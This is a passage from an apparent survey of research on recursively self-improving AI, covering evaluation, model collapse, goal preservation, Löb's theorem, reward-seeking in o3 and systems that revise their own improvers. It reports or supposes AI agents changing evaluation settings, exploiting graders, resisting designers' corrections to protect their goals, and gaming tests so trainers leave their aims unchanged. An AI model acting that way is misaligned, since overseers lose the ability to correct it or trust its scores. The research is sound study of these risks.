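Many researchers skip simpler precautions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the studies evaluated the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes. Only 14% ran and evaluated the whole process at least twice, so for most of them it is hard to know whether another run would have produced the same gain.

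### Better scores and hidden losses

A system overfits when it gets better at the test in ways that don't carry over to other tasks, and this can happen even when the scores have no noise. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study of a robot whose changes kept passing their tests, although the robot never managed the task the changes were meant for.

As training pushes up the score from a learned judge, true quality typically rises at first, peaks and then falls. Chen and colleagues' survey traces this pattern of overfitting to earlier research on reward models. Someone who watches only the score will stop training too late. *RecurSE* (2026) reports an example in which a model trained itself as a judge and learned to check its own judgements. Choosing a version by its accuracy as a judge would have meant picking one from around step 200 of training, but a measure that also took account of the checking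 put the best version near step 130.

A capable system may also be able to alter the test. According to OpenAI, several of its agents gained access to the company's research computers in July 2026 and changed evaluation settings.

*Model collapse* is a loss that builds up over several generations of training. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually degenerate. Suppose one text in a thousand concerns a rare subject. A sample of a thousand texts has about a 37% chance of leaving that subject out. A model trained on that sample won't learn the subject, so it can't pass it on to the next model. A test made up of common cases might not reveal the loss for several generations. Dohmatob and colleagues found, also in 2024, that even a very small share of generated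 data could cause collapse.

Later work has made this look more avoidable. Chen and colleagues' survey describes methods that mix in real data or filter a model's output before training on it. Researchers have also successfully trained image generators on their own output by controlling the build-up of errors. But Zenil argues mathematically that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero.

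These findings are compatible, because hardly any practical system has to learn only from itself. Even Absolute Zero could rely on Python. Chen and colleagues conclude that closed loops degrade, but nobody has established how little outside information would prevent this. Variety can also run out because a system that invents its own tasks may settle on a narrow range that earns high rewards, as SPADE's designer did when it worked without its documents.

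### What checking costs

Tests also take computing power, and in some systems they take most of it. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a series of programming and command-line tasks and counted the tokens used. Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, tested proposed changes by running the agent again on tasks it had already completed. This testing accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the tokens these methods used for improvement.

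That figure leaves out the tokens used to do the tasks themselves. Including them brings verification to roughly half to three-fifths of the total. In one series of 89 tasks, for example, EvoSkill used 182 million tokens on the tasks and 497 million on re-testing versions it had already saved.

Zhang, Li and Wang compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the model read about its recent failures and revised a note to itself, limited to 2,048 tokens. It then used the new note without testing it. The table combines results from two models and two sets of tasks.

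| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (millions) | Verification's share of improvement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 932 | None |
| Notes | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

These results do not show that self-improving systems can do without tests. The notes method still relied on an outside evaluator to identify failed tasks. A bad note is also easy to fix after the next few tasks, unlike a bad change to a model's weights. The methods that used more tokens may have done poorly because their tests were so small. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested each change on only two or four recent tasks. Each task can take millions of tokens, so even these tests use a lot of compute, but they are far too small to tell a good change from a lucky one. Some of the differences in accuracy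 are also small. On one set of tasks, the notes method beat Meta-Harness by one task out of 89.

A system should probably be selective about which changes it tests. More than half of what Meta-Harness spent on improvement went to versions that were not used in any later task.

### Letting the system change the standard

A fixed test eventually stops being useful because the system has either mastered it or learned to exploit it. A system that could revise its own evaluator might keep improving for longer. But a higher score after the evaluator changes could mean either that the system improved or that the test became easier.

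Even people who are trying to keep a test consistent can run into this problem. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a benchmark whose maintainers corrected its grading code. Regrading old results with the new code reversed four of the 136 pairwise rankings and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although the agents' recorded behaviour had not changed.

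*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that develops its own measure of quality while it improves its skills. The measure combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The system searches for combinations that agree with a reference set of ten examples, and the researchers check the result against examples not used in the search. The tests covered writing code, querying databases and writing reports. Using the evolved measure, the system made between 88% and 110% of the gain it made with correct answers or the best available grading guide.

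When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the measure to its fixed reference examples, it collapsed into a detector that gave no useful information, and the system could have kept raising a meaningless score. Removing the procedure that adds and retires detectors didn't cause a collapse. In the report-writing task, the system also developed new skills that exploited the grading guide, which a separate judge detected. After the researchers added a detector for this fault, another judge preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

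*AutoMetrics* (2025) suggests two further checks on an automatically generated measure. The measure should give a lower score when someone deliberately makes an answer worse, and roughly the same score when someone changes the answer without affecting its quality. A measure that gave every answer the same score would pass the second check but fail the first.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which graders and agents improve together. Its name comes partly from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their rivals do too. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares the system to a teacher who holds the standard steady while a student works towards it and raises it only afterwards. Keeping the standard fixed for a time makes the system's scores from that period comparable.

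One of the system's graders, which marked proofs from mathematics olympiads, began with four possible marks and no instructions for choosing among them. An early revision made it much stricter. A later one added an instruction to accept correct proofs that differed from the model solution, and brought its marks closer to human grades. A grader that had only become stricter would have kept rejecting some of these proofs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that successive graders can be compared against a fixed reference, but that scores given by different graders aren't comparable. To find out whether the agents have improved, someone has to grade the old and new ones by the same standard.

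*SkillCoach* (2026) uses such a standard to test a grading guide that a system had itself revised. People listed the important points in 50 pieces of work. The guide covered 71.6% of those points before the revision and 83.7% after it. This is good evidence that the guide improved, because the system hadn't written the list.

An outside standard can compare agents' performance across environments without a list of right answers. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers measure how far an agent falls short of the best agent for each environment in a family, and they prefer the agent whose largest shortfall is smallest. An agent that falls short by 2 points in each of two environments would beat one that falls short by 0 in one and 7 in the other. A system can't do well on this measure by specialising, and evaluators don't need to know how it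 works inside. But someone still has to choose the environments and decide how to score performance in them.

If a system writes much of its own standard, people can still tell whether it has improved, as long as some reference stays outside its control and somebody uses it to compare the old version with the new. If the system can change every reference, it might still be improving, but its scores would no longer be evidence of that. Even a reliable reference doesn't show whether the goal is still worth pursuing. A system may have an accurate test and make steady progress on a question that no longer matters, a problem Chen and colleagues call *frame lock-in*.

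The Gödel machine could replace its standard, the utility function, along with the rest of its software, but only after proving that the replacement would bring more utility as measured by the *current* function. This requirement protects a good standard but also makes a bad one hard to correct.

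## Keeping its aims through self-modification

A change counts as an improvement only relative to an aim. A chess program that starts letting beginners win has become worse if people built it to win, and better if they built it to encourage new players. In most designs the aim stays fixed while other things change. If a system can also replace its aim, "better" could mean better by the old aim or by the new one, and the replacement may count as an improvement by only one of them.

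### Why a system might protect its goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves, and he expected them to protect their goals. By "drives" he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects that these are actions rather than drives, since a system would take them only as a means to whatever goal it has.

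*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them. The agent can predict that with the new goal it would burn books, which is a terrible outcome by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It also has a reason to adopt a faster algorithm, because a faster version of itself would save more books. The same reasoning therefore favours both improving its abilities and keeping its goal.

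To keep its aims through self-modification, a system must choose actions by their predicted effect on a goal and foresee how changing itself would alter what it does later. The goal must also concern the world outside the system. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can simply edit the count without playing any chess.

The system also needs a definite goal to protect. Omohundro accepted that early systems might have goals that were only implicit in their algorithms, but he expected them to work out those goals and write them down as a utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Dropping any one of these preferences would remove the inconsistency, but each choice makes a different city the favourite. Dropping the preference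 for Chicago over Memphis, for example, makes Memphis the favourite. Consistency doesn't determine which preference to drop, so a system could change its aims while clarifying them.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example, by rewarding the system for holding a different function. The function might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent might add a preference for costly retaliation to its utility function and show the new function to its rivals, because a rival that believes the threat may never attack.

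### Which function judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into mathematics and finds where it fails. At each step *t*, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function it will hold at the next step. Its choice depends on how it values the future, and the paper compares these two rules:

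$$V_{\text{present}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{future}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

Here *h_k* is everything that has happened in the world up to step *k*, 𝔼 is an average over what the agent expects, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The important difference is the subscript of *u*. Under the rule on the left, the agent judges every future step by *u_t*, the function it holds now, while under the rule on the right it judges each step by the function it will hold by then. Everitt and colleagues call the first agent *realistic* and the second *hedonistic*. They also consider an *ignorant* agent, which uses its present function but predicts its future behaviour as though modifying itself would make no difference.

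In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it has ten games left, its present function gives 1 for each win, and later games count as much as earlier ones. Suppose also that it would win eight games if it kept this function and lose all ten if it switched, since the new function would give it no reason to prefer one move over another.

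| Action | Games won | Value to a realistic agent | Value to a hedonistic agent | Value to an ignorant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the function | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Switch to "always 1" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The realistic agent keeps its function, since 8 is more than 0. The hedonistic agent switches, since 10 is more than 8. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident.

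Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions. A hedonistic agent always does best by adopting a utility function that always returns the maximum value, because no other function can return more. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally may modify itself, but its later choices will be as good, judged by its original utility function, as if it hadn't. It can therefore accept harmless changes such as faster code, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

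Like the Gödel machine's proof requirement, the theorem applies to bad aims as well as good ones. Suppose the designers realise that they should have asked for instructive games, and that playing them would cut the agent's wins from eight to five. Under the agent's present utility function, accepting the correction is worth 5 and refusing it is worth 8, so the agent has a reason to resist. For the same reason, a realistic agent would prefer to stop learning if its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value.

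The result also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. An agent that kept its function could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### Trusting a successor

Predicting what a modification will do is especially hard when it produces a more capable system. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player would already be as strong. So an agent has to use general facts about how a successor makes decisions to judge whether to trust it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) says that an agent *tiles* if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

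Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This looks like a modest requirement, since the agent relies on *T* itself, but *Löb's theorem* rules it out:

$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

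The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □*P* means "*T* proves *P*". In plain words, if a system can prove that a statement is true if the system proves it, then the system can prove the statement. The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, like a quine: "If *T* proves *L*, then *P*."

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. *T* can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves *L*. Together with *L*, this gives *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves: "If *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*."
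2. Now assume that *T* also proves "If *T* proves *P*, then *P*." Combining the two gives "If *T* proves *L*, then *P*."
3. But this is *L* itself, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can check this proof too, and so it proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "cutting off a hospital's electricity is safe". If *T* could prove that every safety proof in *T* is correct, that would include any proof of *P*, and *T* would therefore prove *P*. It would likewise prove that every other action is safe. A system that could prove all its own safety proofs correct would therefore be useless for telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

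An agent can avoid the problem by building a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then have to use a weaker system than the one before. An agent that started with 100 levels of strength could approve at most 100 successors in a row, which is a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

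Such ideas are also hard to put into software. Researchers formalised a proof system for self-updating programs in HOL, a logic whose proofs computers can check. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of the work, a reviewer noted that the researchers did not seem to have built a working checker for the embedded proofs, though the application seemed to need one.

Another approach is to stop asking for proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this with agents that maximise expected utility, though such agents can distrust their later selves for a different reason. They illustrate it with a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid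 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100) - \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = \$45$$

on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet once the coin has landed on heads, paying is a pure loss, and an agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse. Before the toss, then, such an agent would like to modify its later self.

*Updateless decision theory* removes the conflict by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It only needs to know that its later self will use the same decision rule, not what that self will choose.

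The paper acknowledges that the theorem's assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications, which excludes most of what recursive self-improvement would involve. The agent also has to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of the best move without having found it. The theorem gives a precise account of trust between successive versions of an agent, but it covers few of the changes that a real system would make.

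Hibbard suggests estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. That probability would have to be very small for a system that modifies itself often. If each change has one chance in a thousand of corrupting the system's aims, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one corruption in a thousand changes is about 63%.

### What training does to a model's aims

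The agents in these theorems have an explicit utility function and choose whether to change it. A trained language model has no utility function that anyone can read, and it doesn't choose the changes that a training algorithm makes to its parameters. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed learning rule throughout. Their proof that a realistic agent keeps its aim therefore doesn't show that a model will keep its aims during training.

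In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured one way those aims can shift. A *reward-seeker* acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims. To tell them apart, the researchers made the model they were testing believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

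The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. In one test, the model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

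| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise in most cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty depended on that belief far more than the early version's did.

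A further experiment makes it less likely that the gap widened simply because later models absorbed the documents better. The researchers gave the models conflicting beliefs about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the models sided with the grader more often against users or leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, their behaviour changed comparatively little. The method also correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please. But the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs.

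The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 result also comes from versions without safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) suggests why some kinds of training might produce reward-seeking and others might not. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If training consists of 1,000 attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward on all of them, and so can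 a habit of working out what the grader wants. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick is useful in only 10 attempts, while the habit is still useful in all 1,000.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, emphasises the starting point instead. Traits that are already common get more chances to earn reward, so training can make them more common still.

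Good traits can also generalize beyond the scenarios used to train them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved models on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

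### Choosing an aim and drifting into one

A system chooses an aim if it compares an alternative with its present aim by some standard and adopts the alternative, as the hedonistic chess agent does. It drifts if its aims change as a by-product of something else, without such a comparison. As far as the experiment shows, the o3 versions drifted, because people ran the training and the algorithm adjusted the parameters. Drift is adaptation, since others set the conditions that shape the system's aims. It doesn't give the system more control over those aims, even if they differ from what its developers intended.

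*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) argues that a self-modifying AI should be free to form and revise its own values, and that it is unethical to confine it to values people programmed. But the system would need some standard for deciding which revisions to accept. A fixed standard works much like an unchanging utility function, and if the standard can change, the same question arises about which changes to it to accept. A less drastic option is to give the system a fixed aim of doing what people want and let it revise its beliefs about what that is. It could then change its specific goals without giving up the aim that led it to change them.

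Jaeger would deny that these goals belong to the machine, but goal drift matters either way. Self-improvement could cause it even in a system that would never choose to change its aims. SPADE, which writes its own training environments, learned more when those environments were varied. If variety also makes reward-seeking more likely, a system of this kind could change its own aims by designing a good curriculum, without anyone intending it.

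Checking each successor only against its parent would be a weak safeguard. Suppose a system breaks 5% of its promises, and its evaluator accepts any successor whose rate is at most one percentage point higher than its parent's because it treats such a small rise as noise. After 40 rounds, the rate could reach 45% even though every successor had passed. Comparing each successor with the original system would reveal the change much earlier.

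The experiments on o3 and GPT-OSS-20B followed models that people trained, so they don't measure how quickly aims drift in an agent that modifies itself. Højmark and colleagues' method could help measure this if researchers applied it to each generation of such an agent and kept the tests out of the agent's reach. An ordinary safety test might miss the drift, because a reward-seeker that recognises the test has an incentive to pass it.

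By Omohundro's argument, a system that foresaw such drift would have a reason to prevent it. It might refuse to train on certain tasks, or test its successors' aims before handing over to them. It might also behave as its trainers wanted so that they wouldn't change its real aims. Højmark and colleagues call this *instrumental* reward-seeking, as opposed to seeking reward for its own sake, but they can't distinguish the two with their experiment. An instrumental reward-seeker would be protecting an aim it already had, whereas a system that sought reward for its own sake would have gained a new aim through training.

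## Improving the procedure that makes the improvements

A system might write its own tasks, edit its own code and keep its aims, yet search for improvements in the same way every time. The method of improvement is the fifth condition, and the one that separates recursive from ordinary self-improvement. Researchers have built several systems that can change their method of improvement, but few have properly tested whether the new method is better.

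### A program that takes itself as input

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example, STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), in 2023. It starts with a short program, the seed improver, which takes another program and a way to score it. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best one.

Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. For that it needs a way to score improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs an improver produces:

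$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i)\big) \qquad\qquad I_{t} = I_{t-1}\big(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *s_i* is the starting program for task *i*, *u_i* is its scoring rule, and *I(u_i, s_i)* is the program the improver makes from *s_i*. The second equation applies each improver to itself to get the next. If the seed improver produced programs that scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its own score would be 0.6. A rewritten improver whose programs scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would score 0.7 and replace the seed improver.

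Zelikman's team tested the seed and rewritten improvers on the same tasks, starting from the same programs. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, rewriting helped when the improver used GPT-4, but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. STOP changed only the code around the language model, so its success depended on a model it couldn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains just one simple agent with two tools. Each round adds at most one agent per parent:

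1. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random. Agents with higher test scores have a better chance, but the chance falls with each working child an agent already has.
2. **Diagnosis.** The system looks at the logs of the parent's test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
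4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it seems promising.
5. **Retention.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

As a simplified example of the first step, suppose an agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 10, while a childless agent that scores 30% gets a weight of 30. The weaker agent is therefore three times as likely to be chosen. A system that always edited its best agent would never return to the weaker one, and would miss any good idea that needed a second change before it raised the score.

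After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so all the gains came from the harness. The agents couldn't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. According to a later paper by the same lead author, people had written the procedure that turned test logs into instructions, and the agents couldn't edit it either.

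Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. This version did worse than the full system, which suggests that the later agents were better at editing. But the two versions soon had different agents to edit, so the gap could also come from the quality of the agents being edited.

### Why a better agent may not be a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing its own code is a coding task, although a bug-fixing test may not measure skill at choosing what to change. The assumption is even weaker outside coding, since an agent that learned to write better poems would have no obvious advantage in rewriting its own code.

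The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a team at the Saudi university KAUST built in 2025, showed that the two abilities can diverge even in coding. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the finding as a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for self-improvement. The team therefore judged each agent by its *clade*, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

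| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | 45% | 40% |
| Average score of its four descendants | 40% | 50% |
| Average score of the clade | 41% | 48% |

Agent A codes better than agent B, but B's descendants perform better than A's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which clade (an agent and its descendants) to extend by drawing a plausible success rate for each from the results so far and picking the highest. Clades with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so they still get chances. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true value of each clade could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value by building and testing descendants, which takes a lot of computation.

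Descendants can also be overfitted, doing well on one set of tasks and badly on others, in which case judging agents by their descendants does not help much. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a variant that learns by comparing agents from different lineages on the same task. It raised accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but the resulting harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. For comparison, a harness evolved by the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4 points on one of them.

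### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tries to remove the assumption that skill at a task carries over to self-improvement. It distinguishes a *task agent*, which does the work, from a *meta agent*, which edits agents. If the meta agent can't change, it limits what the system can become. Adding another agent to edit the meta agent only moves the limit to the new agent. A *hyperagent* puts the task agent and the meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself.

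In these experiments, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding and better on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. In the main experiments, people still controlled the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

To measure skill at improving, the researchers use *improvement@k*. A meta agent starts from a given task agent and makes *k* modifications, and the measure is how much the best resulting agent beats the starting one:

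$$\text{improvement@}k = \max_{1 \le j \le k} \text{score}(a_j) - \text{score}(a_0)$$

If the starting agent, *a₀*, scores 0.2 and the best of 50 modified agents scores 0.5, improvement@50 is 0.3. The choice of *k* can affect which meta agent ranks higher, because one that finds easy gains quickly could lead at *k* = 10 and fall behind by *k* = 100.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives results from two of the experiments. In one, hyperagents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score over five runs was 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and 0.372, also over five runs, when the meta agent could edit itself. In the other, hyperagents that had evolved on different tasks were used to improve an agent for grading mathematics. With their meta agents now held fixed, they achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the initial hyperagent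 achieved none.

The second result is better evidence that the improver had improved, because what it had learned was useful in a subject it had never practised. Chen, Zhu and Zheng object that the task agent moved to the new subject along with the meta agent, so the two runs did not start from the same point. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports a further test, in which the transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit.

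### A fair comparison of two improvers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng show why a record of a system's progress can't settle whether its improver got better. They imagine two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver at all would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B:

| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| New improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

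If the system moves from A to B while its improver changes, its gains rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The new improver then looks eight times as good as the old one, although the two are equally good. A better improver may also look worse, because its gains may be smaller once the system is close to its limit. Only a comparison of both improvers from the same starting system supplies the missing combinations of system and improver, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

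Very few studies compare an earlier improver with a later one under equal conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22. But only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets. Another three used identical starting points but did not report whether the budgets matched. Seven compared an improver that could change with one that couldn't, as in the four-legged robot experiment. That design tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver is better than the earlier one.

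### MetaRSI-v1

MetaRSI-v1 is one of the four, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports its comparison in the most detail. The system improves a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters over periods called terms. During each term, a scheduler decides when to create training data, edit the harness or train the model. When the term ends, a meta agent reads the record and revises the scheduler's instructions, including those for diagnosing failures, dividing the budget and deciding when to stop. The scheduler can also revise how each of the three operations proposes changes.

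After the first term, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one and the revised improver on the other. Both had the same allowance of tokens, computing time, candidate changes and test queries, and the results are averages over five runs. The researchers then continued for three more terms. Subtracting the reported gains from the totals gives the combined figures for the third and fourth terms:

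| Average gain in points | Original improver | Improver revised after each term |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Terms 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The second term gives the fairest comparison, because it is the only one in which both improvers started from the same system. The revised improver won by an average of 2.3 points, with a lead of between 1.6 and 3.3 points on each of the four benchmarks. By the fifth term, its advantage had shrunk to 0.7 points, but the ratio of its gain to the original improver's had risen from about 1.5 to 2. Neither trend shows whether the revisions themselves were getting better, because nobody compared each new improver with the previous one starting from the same system.

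Because these budgets exclude the resources used to revise the improver, the result doesn't show that revising it was a good use of them. The original improver might have matched the revised one if it had received the same extra resources.

A lack of room on the benchmarks doesn't fully explain the shrinking gains, since the system's average score was still only about 66.2 at the end of the better path, up from 40.0, though some individual benchmarks may have been closer to their limits. When the researchers ran a version that edited only the harness on six leading models, average gains also fell, from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2. Lack of room is a more likely explanation here, since the average score had reached 91.3. In both cases, people had fixed the tests and the kinds of change allowed in advance. In the five-term experiment, they had also fixed the meta agent that revised the scheduler.

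### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps rewrites that do better on hidden tests. Each research agent gets the same dollar budget for every task to cover its tokens and the cost of running its solutions.

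Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a commercial agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The rewrites included much shorter prompts and a search policy that avoided getting stuck on one approach. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script for one task, so some of the gain on that task may not reflect better research.

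However, the commercial agent ran the outer loop for all eight days. Because this improver never changed, the run was repeated ordinary improvement by the strict definition.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the recursive step separately, in what they call an *ignition test*. They used the agent from step 47 as both the starting system and a new outer agent. In three runs of 50 steps, it improved its own code. In another three, the commercial agent improved the same starting system. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the commercial one.

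The discovered agent reached roughly its final performance after 20 steps, while the commercial agent took about 40. The discovered agent would probably have scored higher on improvement@20, but the two were level on improvement@50. The researchers called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and said more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

The two sides had the same number of steps but may have used different amounts of resources. The difference was probably small, because testing a rewrite takes far more resources than proposing one. The budget excludes both the discovered agent's earlier search and the two years of human work on its rival.

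The tie is also less discouraging than it looks, because the discovered agent descended from a deliberately simplified one and ended up about as good at running the outer loop as a mature product. It may have become a much better improver than its ancestor, but the researchers didn't test the ancestor in that role.

### A formal test for robots

Robots make the same question harder to answer, because trials are slow and some mistakes can't be undone. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formal test in October 2026, and Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, applied it in November. In simplified notation, the main condition is

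$$J\big(\Phi_k(S)\big) > J\big(\Phi_{k-1}(S)\big)$$

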